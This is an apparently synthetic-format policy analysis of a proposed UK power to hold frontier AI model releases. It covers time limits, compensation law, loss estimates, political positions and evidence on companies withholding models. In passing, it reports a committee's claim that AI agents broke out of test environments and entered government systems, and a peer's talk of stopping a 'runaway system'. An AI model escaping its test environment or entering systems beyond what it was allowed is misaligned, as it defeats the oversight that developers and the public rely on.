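Agreed extensions and information requests would count towards the 90 days. The clock would stop only if the developer withheld the model or missed a reasonable deadline, since the developer could otherwise wait for the hold to expire. The limit would apply to the investigation, so a model that the authority had found dangerous would not automatically be cleared for release on day 91. The authority could ban the release, but it would have to repeat its tests every 90 days, and the developer could appeal.

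Critics of a 90-day limit could reasonably ask for 30 days in total, the same as the American voluntary window. Ninety days is longer than the average gap between OpenAI's versions, so a developer might skip Britain for one model and launch the next one there instead. METR produced useful findings in three or four weeks, and AISI often has access before a developer would need to notify anyone. A shorter limit would also discourage the authority from leaving difficult work until the end. But under the 90-day scheme, most models could launch after 15 days, and the longer period would apply only where testers had already found a reason for concern.

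The argument for allowing holds longer than 90 days is that some dangers take time to find. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into the work. Testing whether a model helps novices with biology takes volunteers, training and laboratory time. If a model can work unaided for a week, each attempt at a week-long task also takes a week. Testers can run many attempts at once, but they have to test again each time the developer changes its safeguards, so three rounds of changes would add at least three weeks.

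These arguments are strongest for open weights. Parliament could allow one further hold of 90 days, for weights only, if a judge agreed that specific tests were unfinished and that the authority had not wasted the first 90 days. The developer could still sell API access during that time if the authority had cleared it, so the longer hold would not shut the developer out of the British market entirely.

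## Who bears the loss if a hold proves wrong

A developer could lose millions of pounds in sales during a 90-day hold on a model that the authority later concludes was harmless. The developer would usually bear that loss, even if a court later quashed the order, because English law currently gives no general right to compensation for unlawful decisions by public bodies. A private company that went to court to stop a competitor's launch would have to bear much more of the risk.

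### The promise a private claimant makes

Suppose a software company believes a new AI model contains its trade secrets. It asks the High Court for an interim injunction, an order that would stop the launch until trial. The judge does not yet know who is right, so the company must normally give a cross-undertaking in damages, a promise to the court to pay the developer's losses if the order proves unjustified. Courts have required this promise since the first half of the 19th century. A claimant can refuse, but will then not normally get the injunction.

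The promise also affects whether the judge makes the order. isurv's *American Cyanamid Co v Ethicon Ltd*, a summary of the leading 1975 case, sets out the test. The judge asks whether there is a serious question to try and whether money would adequately compensate the claimant later. If it would not, the judge asks whether the claimant's promise would adequately compensate the defendant. A promise from a company with no money is worth little, so the company's application may fail.

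If the injunction proves unjustified, the court decides whether to enforce the claimant's promise to cover the resulting loss, and it probably measures that loss as it would for a breach of contract. The claimant may have to pay even if it acted honestly and carefully. Judges can extend the promise to people outside the case. In a 1981 shipping case, a claimant had to cover any income that a port authority lost because an injunction kept a ship in its port.

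### Why public authorities are usually excused

In 1973 the government set maximum prices for tranquillisers made by Hoffmann-La Roche. The company argued that the price order was invalid because the Monopolies Commission had treated it unfairly, and it threatened to charge more than the maximum. Ministers sought an interim injunction but refused to give a cross-undertaking, a promise to compensate the company if the injunction proved wrong. In *F Hoffmann La Roche and Co A G v Secretary of State* (1975), the House of Lords granted the injunction without that promise.

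The judges in the majority gave different reasons. Lord Reid thought that the government should have to give an undertaking only in special circumstances. Lord Diplock preferred to decide on the facts of each case, but stressed that ministers had a duty to enforce the law and that taxpayers would fund any payment. Both Houses of Parliament had approved the price order, so he thought the courts should enforce it unless the company showed a strong case that it was invalid. Lord Cross accepted that an undertaking might be fair if a company argued that an order did not cover its conduct, rather than that the order was invalid.

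Lord Wilberforce dissented because the government stood to gain from the injunction. The National Health Service bought the drugs, and without an undertaking it would keep the savings from the lower prices even if the government lost the case.

The modern authority is the UK Supreme Court's *The Financial Services Authority v Sinaloa Gold plc and others* (2013). In December 2010 the Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, obtained an injunction freezing the assets of a company it accused of promoting shares illegally. Barclays, which held six of the company's accounts, wanted the FSA to promise to cover innocent third parties' losses. The FSA agreed to pay their reasonable costs of complying with the order, such as searching for accounts, but not their wider losses. All five judges sided with the FSA.

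Lord Mance reasoned that a private claimant chooses to sue in its own interest and should back that choice with its own money. A public authority often has a duty to act and has only the funds assigned to it, so an open-ended liability might deter it from enforcing the law. He rejected the argument that an authority with a strong case needs no undertaking, since an undertaking is meant to cover the possibility that the case is wrong. But he thought a court should require one from an authority only if the circumstances justified it. Anyone who feared a loss could ask for protection.

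An AI authority with a standstill power would rarely face this question, because it could order a hold without going to court. The FSA could already freeze authorised firms' assets without a court order, and it was not liable for honest mistakes. Lord Mance thought it would be inconsistent to make the FSA accept liability only when it had to ask a judge.

The question would arise if the AI authority sought an injunction, for instance to stop a developer from publishing weights during a hold. The developer's best argument for an undertaking might be that the hold did not cover its release, perhaps because the model was only a minor update. Lord Cross's reasoning gives that argument some support, although Lord Mance did not accept that reasoning as the dividing line between public and private claims. A website ordered to remove the weights could reasonably ask for the cost of finding and deleting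 the files, but would find it much harder to recover lost income.

### Suing after a mistaken hold

Once the hold had ended, a developer could also sue for damages for misfeasance in public office. It would have to show that an official intended to harm it, or acted unlawfully while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that the act was illegal and likely to harm it. An official who held a model to punish a company for criticising ministers could be liable, but a tester who misread a result would not be.

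A developer's negligence claim would probably fail even if officials had been careless. In *Jain v Trent Strategic Health Authority* (2009), a health authority persuaded a magistrate to close a nursing home immediately, without telling its owners. A tribunal later found that the closure was unjustified, but by then the residents had left and the business had collapsed. The House of Lords held that the authority owed the owners no duty of care, because its powers existed to protect the residents. An AI authority's powers would exist to protect the public, so a court would probably hold that it owed developers no duty of care either.

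The Human Rights Act offers a more realistic route. Section 8 lets a court award damages for a breach of a Convention right, but only if they are necessary to give the claimant "just satisfaction" once the court has considered any other remedy, such as quashing the order. The claimant normally has a year to sue. The developer would have to prove a breach of A1P1, and sales it only hoped to make are not possessions, so the court might exclude much of its loss. Even so, Bank Mellat sought more than £1 billion after the Supreme Court quashed the Treasury's order against it, and the government settled in 2019 for an undisclosed sum.

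Parliament has given financial regulators further protection. The FCA and its staff, like the FSA and its staff before them, are not liable in damages for anything they do, or fail to do, in carrying out the regulator's functions. This immunity does not cover acts in bad faith or prevent an award of damages for a breach of the Human Rights Act.

The FCA's immunity does not stop a court from quashing its decisions, and a firm can complain to an independent investigator. Negligence claims against regulators are already difficult, so the immunity's main practical benefit may be to end weak claims early. An AI authority would have no such immunity unless Parliament provided it.

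### When councils pay for stopping work

Planning law takes a different approach. If someone builds or uses land without permission, the council can serve an enforcement notice requiring them to put things right. An appeal can delay that notice for months, so the council can add a stop notice, which bans the activity in the meantime. Section 186, in *Part VII Enforcement*, of the Town and Country Planning Act 1990, makes the council liable for compensation if one of these things happens:

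- an appeal overturns the enforcement notice, except on the ground that the activity deserves permission
- someone varies the enforcement notice, again except on that ground, so that it no longer covers the banned activity
- the council withdraws the enforcement notice for a reason other than granting permission
- the council withdraws the stop notice.

The council's payment covers loss directly attributable to the ban, including money the claimant owes others for breaking contracts to comply with it. The claimant does not have to show that the council was careless. But the council pays nothing for stopping an activity that did breach planning control, or for losses the claimant could have avoided by answering its formal questions or otherwise cooperating. Those exclusions would suit AI well, since a developer could not claim for weeks of delay it caused by withholding test results.

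A council can also serve a temporary stop notice, which takes effect at once and needs no enforcement notice. Under the *Town and Country Planning Act 1990*, the council owes compensation only if the activity already had permission, if the council or an appeal certifies that it was lawful, or if the council withdraws the notice for a reason other than having since granted permission.

Successful claims seem to be rare. Jonathan Mitchell reports in Local Government Lawyer that no court had interpreted section 186 before *Huddlestone v Bassetlaw*. In 2019, ten years after that dispute began, the Court of Appeal rejected the landowner's claim, even though an earlier appeal had overturned the enforcement notice.

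### Whether compensation deters councils

Councils seldom use stop notices. Arup's *Research into the Review of the Planning Enforcement System in Wales* (2013), a study for the Welsh Government, surveyed all 25 Welsh planning authorities and received 23 replies. Over 30 months, the respondents had served 603 enforcement notices but only five stop notices, and none reported paying compensation for one. Bradford Council says it uses stop notices very selectively and mentions the risk of compensation.

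These figures alone do not prove that compensation deters councils, because most breaches can wait for an ordinary enforcement notice, but interviews and legal advice support that explanation more directly. Arup's interviewees thought Scottish authorities were more willing to use temporary stop notices because the recipient could not appeal and the threat of compensation was low. The law firm Ashfords writes in *Should councils consider greater use of temporary stop notices* that the risk of having to pay compensation should be slim but is probably the main reason councils have been reluctant to use these notices.

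Having to pay compensation can also discourage a council from ending an order. Arup describes an English council that stopped building work within three hours of a complaint, to protect some trees. The builder soon complied, but the council left the temporary notice in force because withdrawing it might have led to a claim, and instead wrote to the builder to confirm that work could continue. An AI authority that had to pay whenever it lifted a hold early would have the same reason to leave it in place, and a customer's lawyers might not accept an informal letter as permission to use the model.

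Building preservation notices are an even closer parallel to an AI hold. According to Historic England's *Planning Bulletin* (2023), a council can use one to protect a threatened historic building while officials consider whether to list it. Under the *Planning (Listed Buildings and Conservation Areas) Act 1990*, the council could owe compensation if the building was not listed, even if its concern had been reasonable. Parliament legislated in 2023 to remove that duty in England.

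In Hansard's *Levelling-up and Regeneration Bill Debate* (2023), the minister, Lord Parkinson, told the Lords that the duty to pay compensation was a "hindrance" to serving the notices. The Earl of Lytton objected that owners should not lose the enjoyment of their property without proper compensation. *Levelling Up and Regeneration Act 2023*, by the planning consultancy Lichfields, predicted that more councils would seek notices once they no longer risked having to pay compensation. A count of notices before and after the change would be much better evidence than this forecast.

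### The loss from a 60-day hold

The table shows estimates of what a developer would lose from a 60-day hold that covered only the UK. Every input is an assumption. One is that the developer saves running costs equal to 40% of the sales it loses, because it doesn't have to pay for computing power to serve those customers. "Postponed" sales are those the developer still makes after the hold, on top of the sales it would have made then anyway.

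| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual UK revenue | £200 million | £600 million | £2 billion |
| Share due to the new model | 25% | 40% | 60% |
| Expected sales in 60 days | £8.2 million | £39.5 million | £197.3 million |
| Sales merely postponed | 75% | 50% | 20% |
| Sales lost for good | £2.1 million | £19.7 million | £157.8 million |
| Lost profit | £1.2 million | £11.8 million | £94.7 million |

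If the testing body had an annual budget of £70 million, compensation for one hold would take about 2% of it in the low case, 17% in the middle case and 135% in the high case. The lost profit depends heavily on the share of purchases that customers postpone rather than abandon. If that share were 80% instead of 50% in the middle case, the lost profit would fall to £4.7 million. A business that wants the model for a two-year project may well wait, but one that pays by the day for automated work cannot buy the missed days later.

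The estimate leaves out revenue lost from customers who switch permanently to a competitor, and losses to British businesses that had planned to use the model. It also leaves out lost sales abroad, which could be far larger if the developer delayed its launch everywhere.

In the earlier example of 40 releases a year, a waiting period led to full reviews of 3.8 harmless models. At £11.8 million per model, compensation for these mistaken holds would total £45 million a year, or 64% of the testing body's budget, even if its staff had made no avoidable errors.

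### Three ways to share the loss

Parliament could give the AI authority immunity, apart from the exceptions for bad faith and human rights. It could pay capped compensation, say up to £5 million, whenever the authority cleared a model after holding it. Or it could compensate developers only for unreasonable delay, such as a deadline missed without good reason or a hold that continued after the authority's own tests had removed the grounds for it.

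If the authority holds a model for 60 days and then clears it, the middle estimate of the loss is £11.8 million, or about £197,000 a day. The payment depends on whether the testers needed all 60 days.

| Rule | Testing takes all 60 days | Tests clear the model on day 40, but the hold continues to day 60 | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full immunity | Nothing | Nothing | Officials hold too many models for too long |
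| Compensation capped at £5 million | £5 million | £5 million | Officials hesitate to start a hold or to admit it was unnecessary |
| Compensation for unreasonable delay | Nothing | £3.9 million | Officials refuse approval to avoid missing a deadline |

Full immunity would protect an authority that might otherwise be too timid to confront a large company, but it would not restrain an over-cautious one, since the developer would bear the losses caused by the officials' caution. The legal scholar Adrian Zuckerman, whose criticism of the 1975 decision Lord Mance discussed, argued that having to give an undertaking can make an authority more careful before it interferes with someone's liberty. Judicial review would be some check on the authority, but a 60-day hold could end before the court reached a decision.

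Capped compensation would spread some of the cost of protecting the public, which is fairer to a developer that has done nothing wrong. But the authority would then owe money for wrongly holding a harmless model, while the victims of a dangerous model it let through would probably have no claim against it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists inadequate liability and redress among the gaps in Britain's AI safety framework, so those victims might struggle to recover anything from the developer either.

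A cap would also help developers unevenly. A £5 million payment would cover all of the loss in the low case, 42% in the middle case and only 5% in the high case. A higher cap would help the largest companies most, although they are best able to absorb a delay.

Compensation for unreasonable delay is the best of the three options. Officials could act on a worrying test result without risking a large payment if later tests were reassuring, but they would have a reason to finish those tests and lift the hold promptly. Developers would still bear the cost of a reasonable investigation. That cost is easier to justify if the law sets a short time limit, because developers can then plan for the possible delay and write it into their contracts.

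Under this rule, officials about to miss a deadline could avoid paying by refusing approval, so the developer would need a quick appeal to a tribunal that could treat a refusal without proper grounds as unreasonable delay. The developer would also get no compensation under the rule for a hold that was unlawful from the start but ended on time. The Human Rights Act would cover part of that gap, since an order without a legal basis would breach A1P1 if it interfered with the developer's possessions.

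Compensation should come from central government rather than the testing budget, because the next review would be slower if AISI had to dismiss testers to pay it. The authority could publish the reason for each payment so that Parliament would notice repeated delays. Ministers should also be able to help a small developer that even a reasonable hold might bankrupt, since *Mott* shows that a restriction can be unlawful without compensation if one person bears too much of the loss.

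## Political support, opposition and the risk of losing access to models

Any hold would need an Act of Parliament, and so would a scheme to compensate developers for unreasonable delay. On 6 December 2026 the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, opposed a much smaller step, a legal requirement for independent testing of frontier models before release. He said Britain might lose access to the best models as a result. Two years earlier, Labour had been more willing to legislate.

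### From Labour's manifesto to the Burnham government

Labour won the July 2024 election on a manifesto that promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's plans for legislation, said only that ministers would seek to establish appropriate requirements for these companies, and it listed no AI bill.

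In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. The Guardian later reported that this short bill would have required companies to hand over their large language models to AISI for testing. This would have delayed a model's release only if the bill had also required companies to wait for the test results.

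Keir Starmer's government kept postponing the bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers wanted to align with the new Trump administration and feared the bill would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June, Kyle was planning a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, which delayed it until the next session of Parliament. Starmer left office in July 2026 without passing one.

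Andy Burnham gave AI more prominence by letting his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, attend Cabinet and by setting up an AI Taskforce under Lord Vallance that reports directly to the Prime Minister. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Burnham also told his party conference he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to develop a global code on AI.

Narayan has been cautious about domestic legislation. On 23 September, he wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). At the party conference soon afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because the country lacked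 the energy and data centres to build it and its copyright law made training a frontier language model there illegal.

John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the copyright owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime. Narayan's argument also has little bearing on a hold, which would mostly affect models trained abroad. When Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London, it dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK.

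The government's measures deal mainly with what happens after a release. In October Narayan announced more use of AI to repair government software and a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. Narayan also said the government could not rely solely on developers to assess their own models, which is an argument for independent testing. Ministers support such testing as long as it stays voluntary.

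### Reynolds's objection

Reynolds told the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that the difficulty would be if Britain took a legal step "and as a result of that, lost access to the frontier models". *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he also said no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that having rules with nobody to regulate would be as bad as having all the companies and no rules. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) quotes him as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law.

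He argued first that a British law would achieve little because the United States and China are competing to build these models and neither would slow down for Britain. This argument largely holds for cyber attacks from abroad, but less so for unreliable products sold to British customers. His second argument, that the law would cause Britain to lose access to models, is a prediction about how companies would behave.

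"Access" can also mean different things. Reynolds was talking about British access to frontier models in general, while The Guardian reported officials' fear that AISI could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created. A company could refuse AISI early access and still sell the finished model in Britain, as two American companies did in September.

It is also unclear how firmly the government as a whole opposes legal testing powers. On Smith's reading, the clause ministers added to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in October would let them require foreign developers to test their models.

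### Supporters of legislation

Byrne replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, argues that safety rules would increase the use of AI, because businesses and the public will not adopt it widely if they do not trust it. The committee says that trust has been damaged by recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and entered government systems. It also argues that a government accountable to Parliament should decide which risks society accepts. AISI's voluntary agreements leave that decision to the developer.

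The day before Reynolds's interview, Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for independent testing of the most advanced models before release. She also asked developers to put network defenders first when a model has serious offensive abilities, and to keep a human in charge of decisions as AI systems become more autonomous. In a speech in Qatar, she said that "released models cannot be recalled" (quoted in Lin, 2026, *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China*).

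Campaigners can cite Metreweli's reasoning to support a hold, particularly for open weights, but she addressed her requests to developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" and did not ask Parliament for a law. Her position is therefore compatible with Reynolds's if the companies agree to the tests. She also pointed to how little money goes into testing, and estimated that AISI receives 0.004% of global AI spending, or £4 in every £100,000 (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*).

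The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants broader legislation, and in September it called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI and strong sanctions for organisations that damage people's rights. Its examples of harm included sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and software that flags workers for disciplinary action without good reason. Most of these harms come from how someone uses an AI system, so banning particular uses would address them better than delaying a model's launch. The proposed regulator could still administer such a delay if Parliament gave it technical staff.

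Some peers want an emergency shutdown power. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who also sought legal powers for AISI, proposed an amendment to the cyber bill that would let the government shut down AI systems and data centres that threatened national security. He called it a "vital safety net" for stopping a runaway system before it could damage critical infrastructure, according to Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The power would apply to systems already running, so it could delay a release only if ministers could also use it against a planned launch.

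Backbenchers and peers have been pressing for AI legislation. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, got a bill to create an AI authority through the Lords in May 2024, but it fell when Parliament dissolved for the election. In August 2025, 60 parliamentarians signed a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking an international safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the promised safety information. By the end of 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

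The campaigners' case became more prominent in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, said Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than one in ten. On the same BBC programme as Reynolds, Jaan Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, called for a pause in AI training. A British hold on releases would still let companies train models and use them internally.

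### What the public and developers say

Polls show strong support for some kind of power to stop AI products, although the best-known British surveys are almost two years old.

| Survey | Sample | What it asked about | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Lovelace Institute and Alan Turing Institute, late 2024 | 3,513 UK residents | Whether it is important that government or regulators can stop the use of an AI product that poses a risk of serious harm to the public | 88% |
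| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | A law requiring AI developers to prove their systems are safe before release | 87% |

The first survey found support for something like a standstill power, although the question was about stopping a product's use, not its launch. The power described in the second survey is closer to pre-clearance. Neither result shows how many people would still agree if British users had to wait two months for a model that Americans already had. Public opinion might be much less favourable if the law led to Britain losing a popular product. ControlAI, which sponsored one of the surveys, campaigns for stricter laws and had an interest in the answer. Its sponsorship is unlikely to explain most of the support, because the other survey found a similar figure.

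Developers disagree. Anthropic has proposed letting an American agency block releases on listed grounds, but OpenAI's plan would not let an outside evaluator stop a launch. In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed, though Google warned that the EU's rules could slow the deployment of AI in Europe.

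Companies sometimes threaten to leave a market and then stay. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave, and it has continued to sell its models there.

### Evidence from 375 releases

The best evidence on lost access comes from GovAI's study of 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay.

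| | UK | EU |
|---|---|---|
| All releases delayed or withheld | 7% (about 26) | 11% (about 41) |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 15% | about 26% |
| Delay to the model ranked most capable at the time | None | 71 days, for one web app |

Across both markets, the study tentatively attributed 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Data protection problems arose especially where companies trained on personal data, and models that handled images, audio or live video had more difficulty than text-only models.

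Reynolds can fairly cite these findings as proof that companies withhold models because of regulation. But about 93% of releases reached Britain without a delay, and the problem became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, the companies did not delay or withhold any public release in either market. The study also found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had caused a delay. That finding has limited weight because the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

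Britain and the EU had broadly similar data protection laws but different results. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to AI. Meta gave a similar explanation in 2024, when it decided to withhold an image-interpreting model from the EU but planned to release it in the UK. Companies may therefore object to unpredictable rules more than to strict ones, which favours a hold with a published standard and a fixed end date.

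### Why a release hold could be different

Past delays over data protection may overstate how strongly companies would react to a hold. A data protection problem can require a company to change its training data or redesign a product without knowing when the regulator will be satisfied. A 15-day waiting period has a known end, and a developer can use the time to prepare its launch. Most large developers already test for dangerous abilities, so filing the results would add little work.

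There are also reasons to expect a worse reaction to a hold. It would apply to the most capable models, and GovAI's study found no case of British data protection law delaying one of these. It might require a company to share its tests or its unreleased model with a foreign government. Britain would also be acting alone. A company that adapts to EU data protection law gains access to a much larger market and also meets most of the British requirements, whereas a British hold would require separate work for one country.

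The commercial cost of a short hold is modest. In the middle case of the earlier estimate, a new model brought its developer £240 million a year in UK sales, and a 60-day hold cost the developer £11.8 million in profit. On the same assumptions, a 15-day hold would cost about £3 million, while keeping the model out of Britain for a year would cost about £72 million. A company interested only in its British profits would wait. It might withhold the model if it feared that other countries would copy the law, since giving up a year's profit in Britain could cost less than waiting for approval in 20 countries.

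A long hold would reduce access even if every company obeyed it. OpenAI has been releasing a new version about every eight weeks. If each one had to wait 60 days, British customers would always be about one version behind American ones. With a 15-day wait, they would have the latest version most of the time.

The EU will soon provide better evidence on Reynolds's prediction, because its AI Office can now enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The prediction will look less plausible if American companies keep launching their best models there on time. If they begin to skip the EU, they will probably skip a smaller market such as Britain too.

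### The American request to test first

AISI lost early access to some models in September 2026 without any new British law. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to a Politico report described by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior official told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that the same policy applied to every new frontier model.

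The White House wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, as Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports. This aim is reasonable because a model that finds software vulnerabilities gives an advantage to whoever has it first. But withholding the models left AISI unable to warn British hospitals or energy companies about them before their public release. Kelly notes that this was the second time in a month Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

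AISI had regained some access by 12 October, when Narayan said that it was testing the latest models, although he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon. By early December AISI had also found that two OpenAI tools could beat its hardest hacking test in five hours. Neither fact shows that AISI now sees every American model before launch.

Both sides can cite this episode. For Reynolds, it shows how much Britain depends on the US government's goodwill, which a new law might damage. The Trump administration has already linked technology to other disputes. In December 2025 it suspended a technology agreement with Britain, reportedly over disagreements including Britain's digital services tax and food standards. GovAI concluded that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation.

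Byrne takes the episode to show that avoiding legislation did not protect AISI's access. Under a legal duty to let AISI test models before release, the companies could still have obeyed the White House and launched in the United States on 22 September, but they could not have launched in Britain until AISI had tested the models. British customers would have had to wait, but AISI would not have gone without access. Whether that would have been an improvement depends on how dangerous the models were, which AISI could not know without testing them.

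### Which form of hold could pass

Labour has a large majority in the Commons, so almost no AI law can pass without ministers' support. The Lords could add a hold to the cyber bill, but the Commons could remove it, and peers usually give way to the elected house. The realistic options are therefore those Reynolds could accept without abandoning his argument about access.

| Form of hold | Likely supporters | Main political obstacle | Risk to access |
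|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency power | Peers, and ministers who want a power in reserve | Agreeing what counts as an emergency | Low until ministers use it |
| 15-day waiting period | MPs who want safety evidence before release | Reynolds's opposition to a legal testing duty | Low if developers notify early |
| Hold aligned with American testing | Ministers who want to stay close to Washington | The US government must share models in time | Very low if the tests overlap |
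| Full approval | Campaigners such as ControlAI | A large new regulator and a delay to every covered model | High |

An emergency power has the best chance of winning political support. It would place no requirements on developers in ordinary times, and ministers could present it as a national security measure, like the powers of direction already in the cyber bill. Polling suggests that the public would approve. The political difficulty would come when a minister first used it against an American company, probably within days of a model's launch and perhaps against Washington's wishes, so a minister might hesitate even with strong evidence from AISI. A written standard and a short time limit would make the power easier to use and defend.

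A short waiting period would protect the public better, because AISI would be sure of seeing each covered model before its British launch. But it amounts to the legal testing duty that Reynolds rejected, so it would probably need a change of policy. Ministers could make that change more easily if EU enforcement did not drive companies away, or if Congress made testing compulsory in the United States.

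Aligning the hold with American testing would most directly answer the argument that the UK could lose access to models. Suppose a company gives its model to the US government for 30 days, then opens it to trusted partners for 13 days before the public launch, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. If AISI received the model at the start of the partner stage, a 15-day British wait would end two days after the American launch, and if AISI tested alongside the Americans, the wait would add no delay.

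This option depends on US cooperation, and the September request suggests that the US government is not ready to share models that early. The US framework is also voluntary and excludes open models, so a British law that relied on it would not cover the Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. Ministers could reduce the problem by starting the 15 days whenever AISI receives a model, whether or not the US has tested it.

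The present government is very unlikely to require full approval before release. This would need many more testers than AISI has. Of the possible powers, it would also delay harmless models the most and give companies the strongest reason to release in Britain last. A disaster could make the government more willing to require it, as thalidomide did for medicines.
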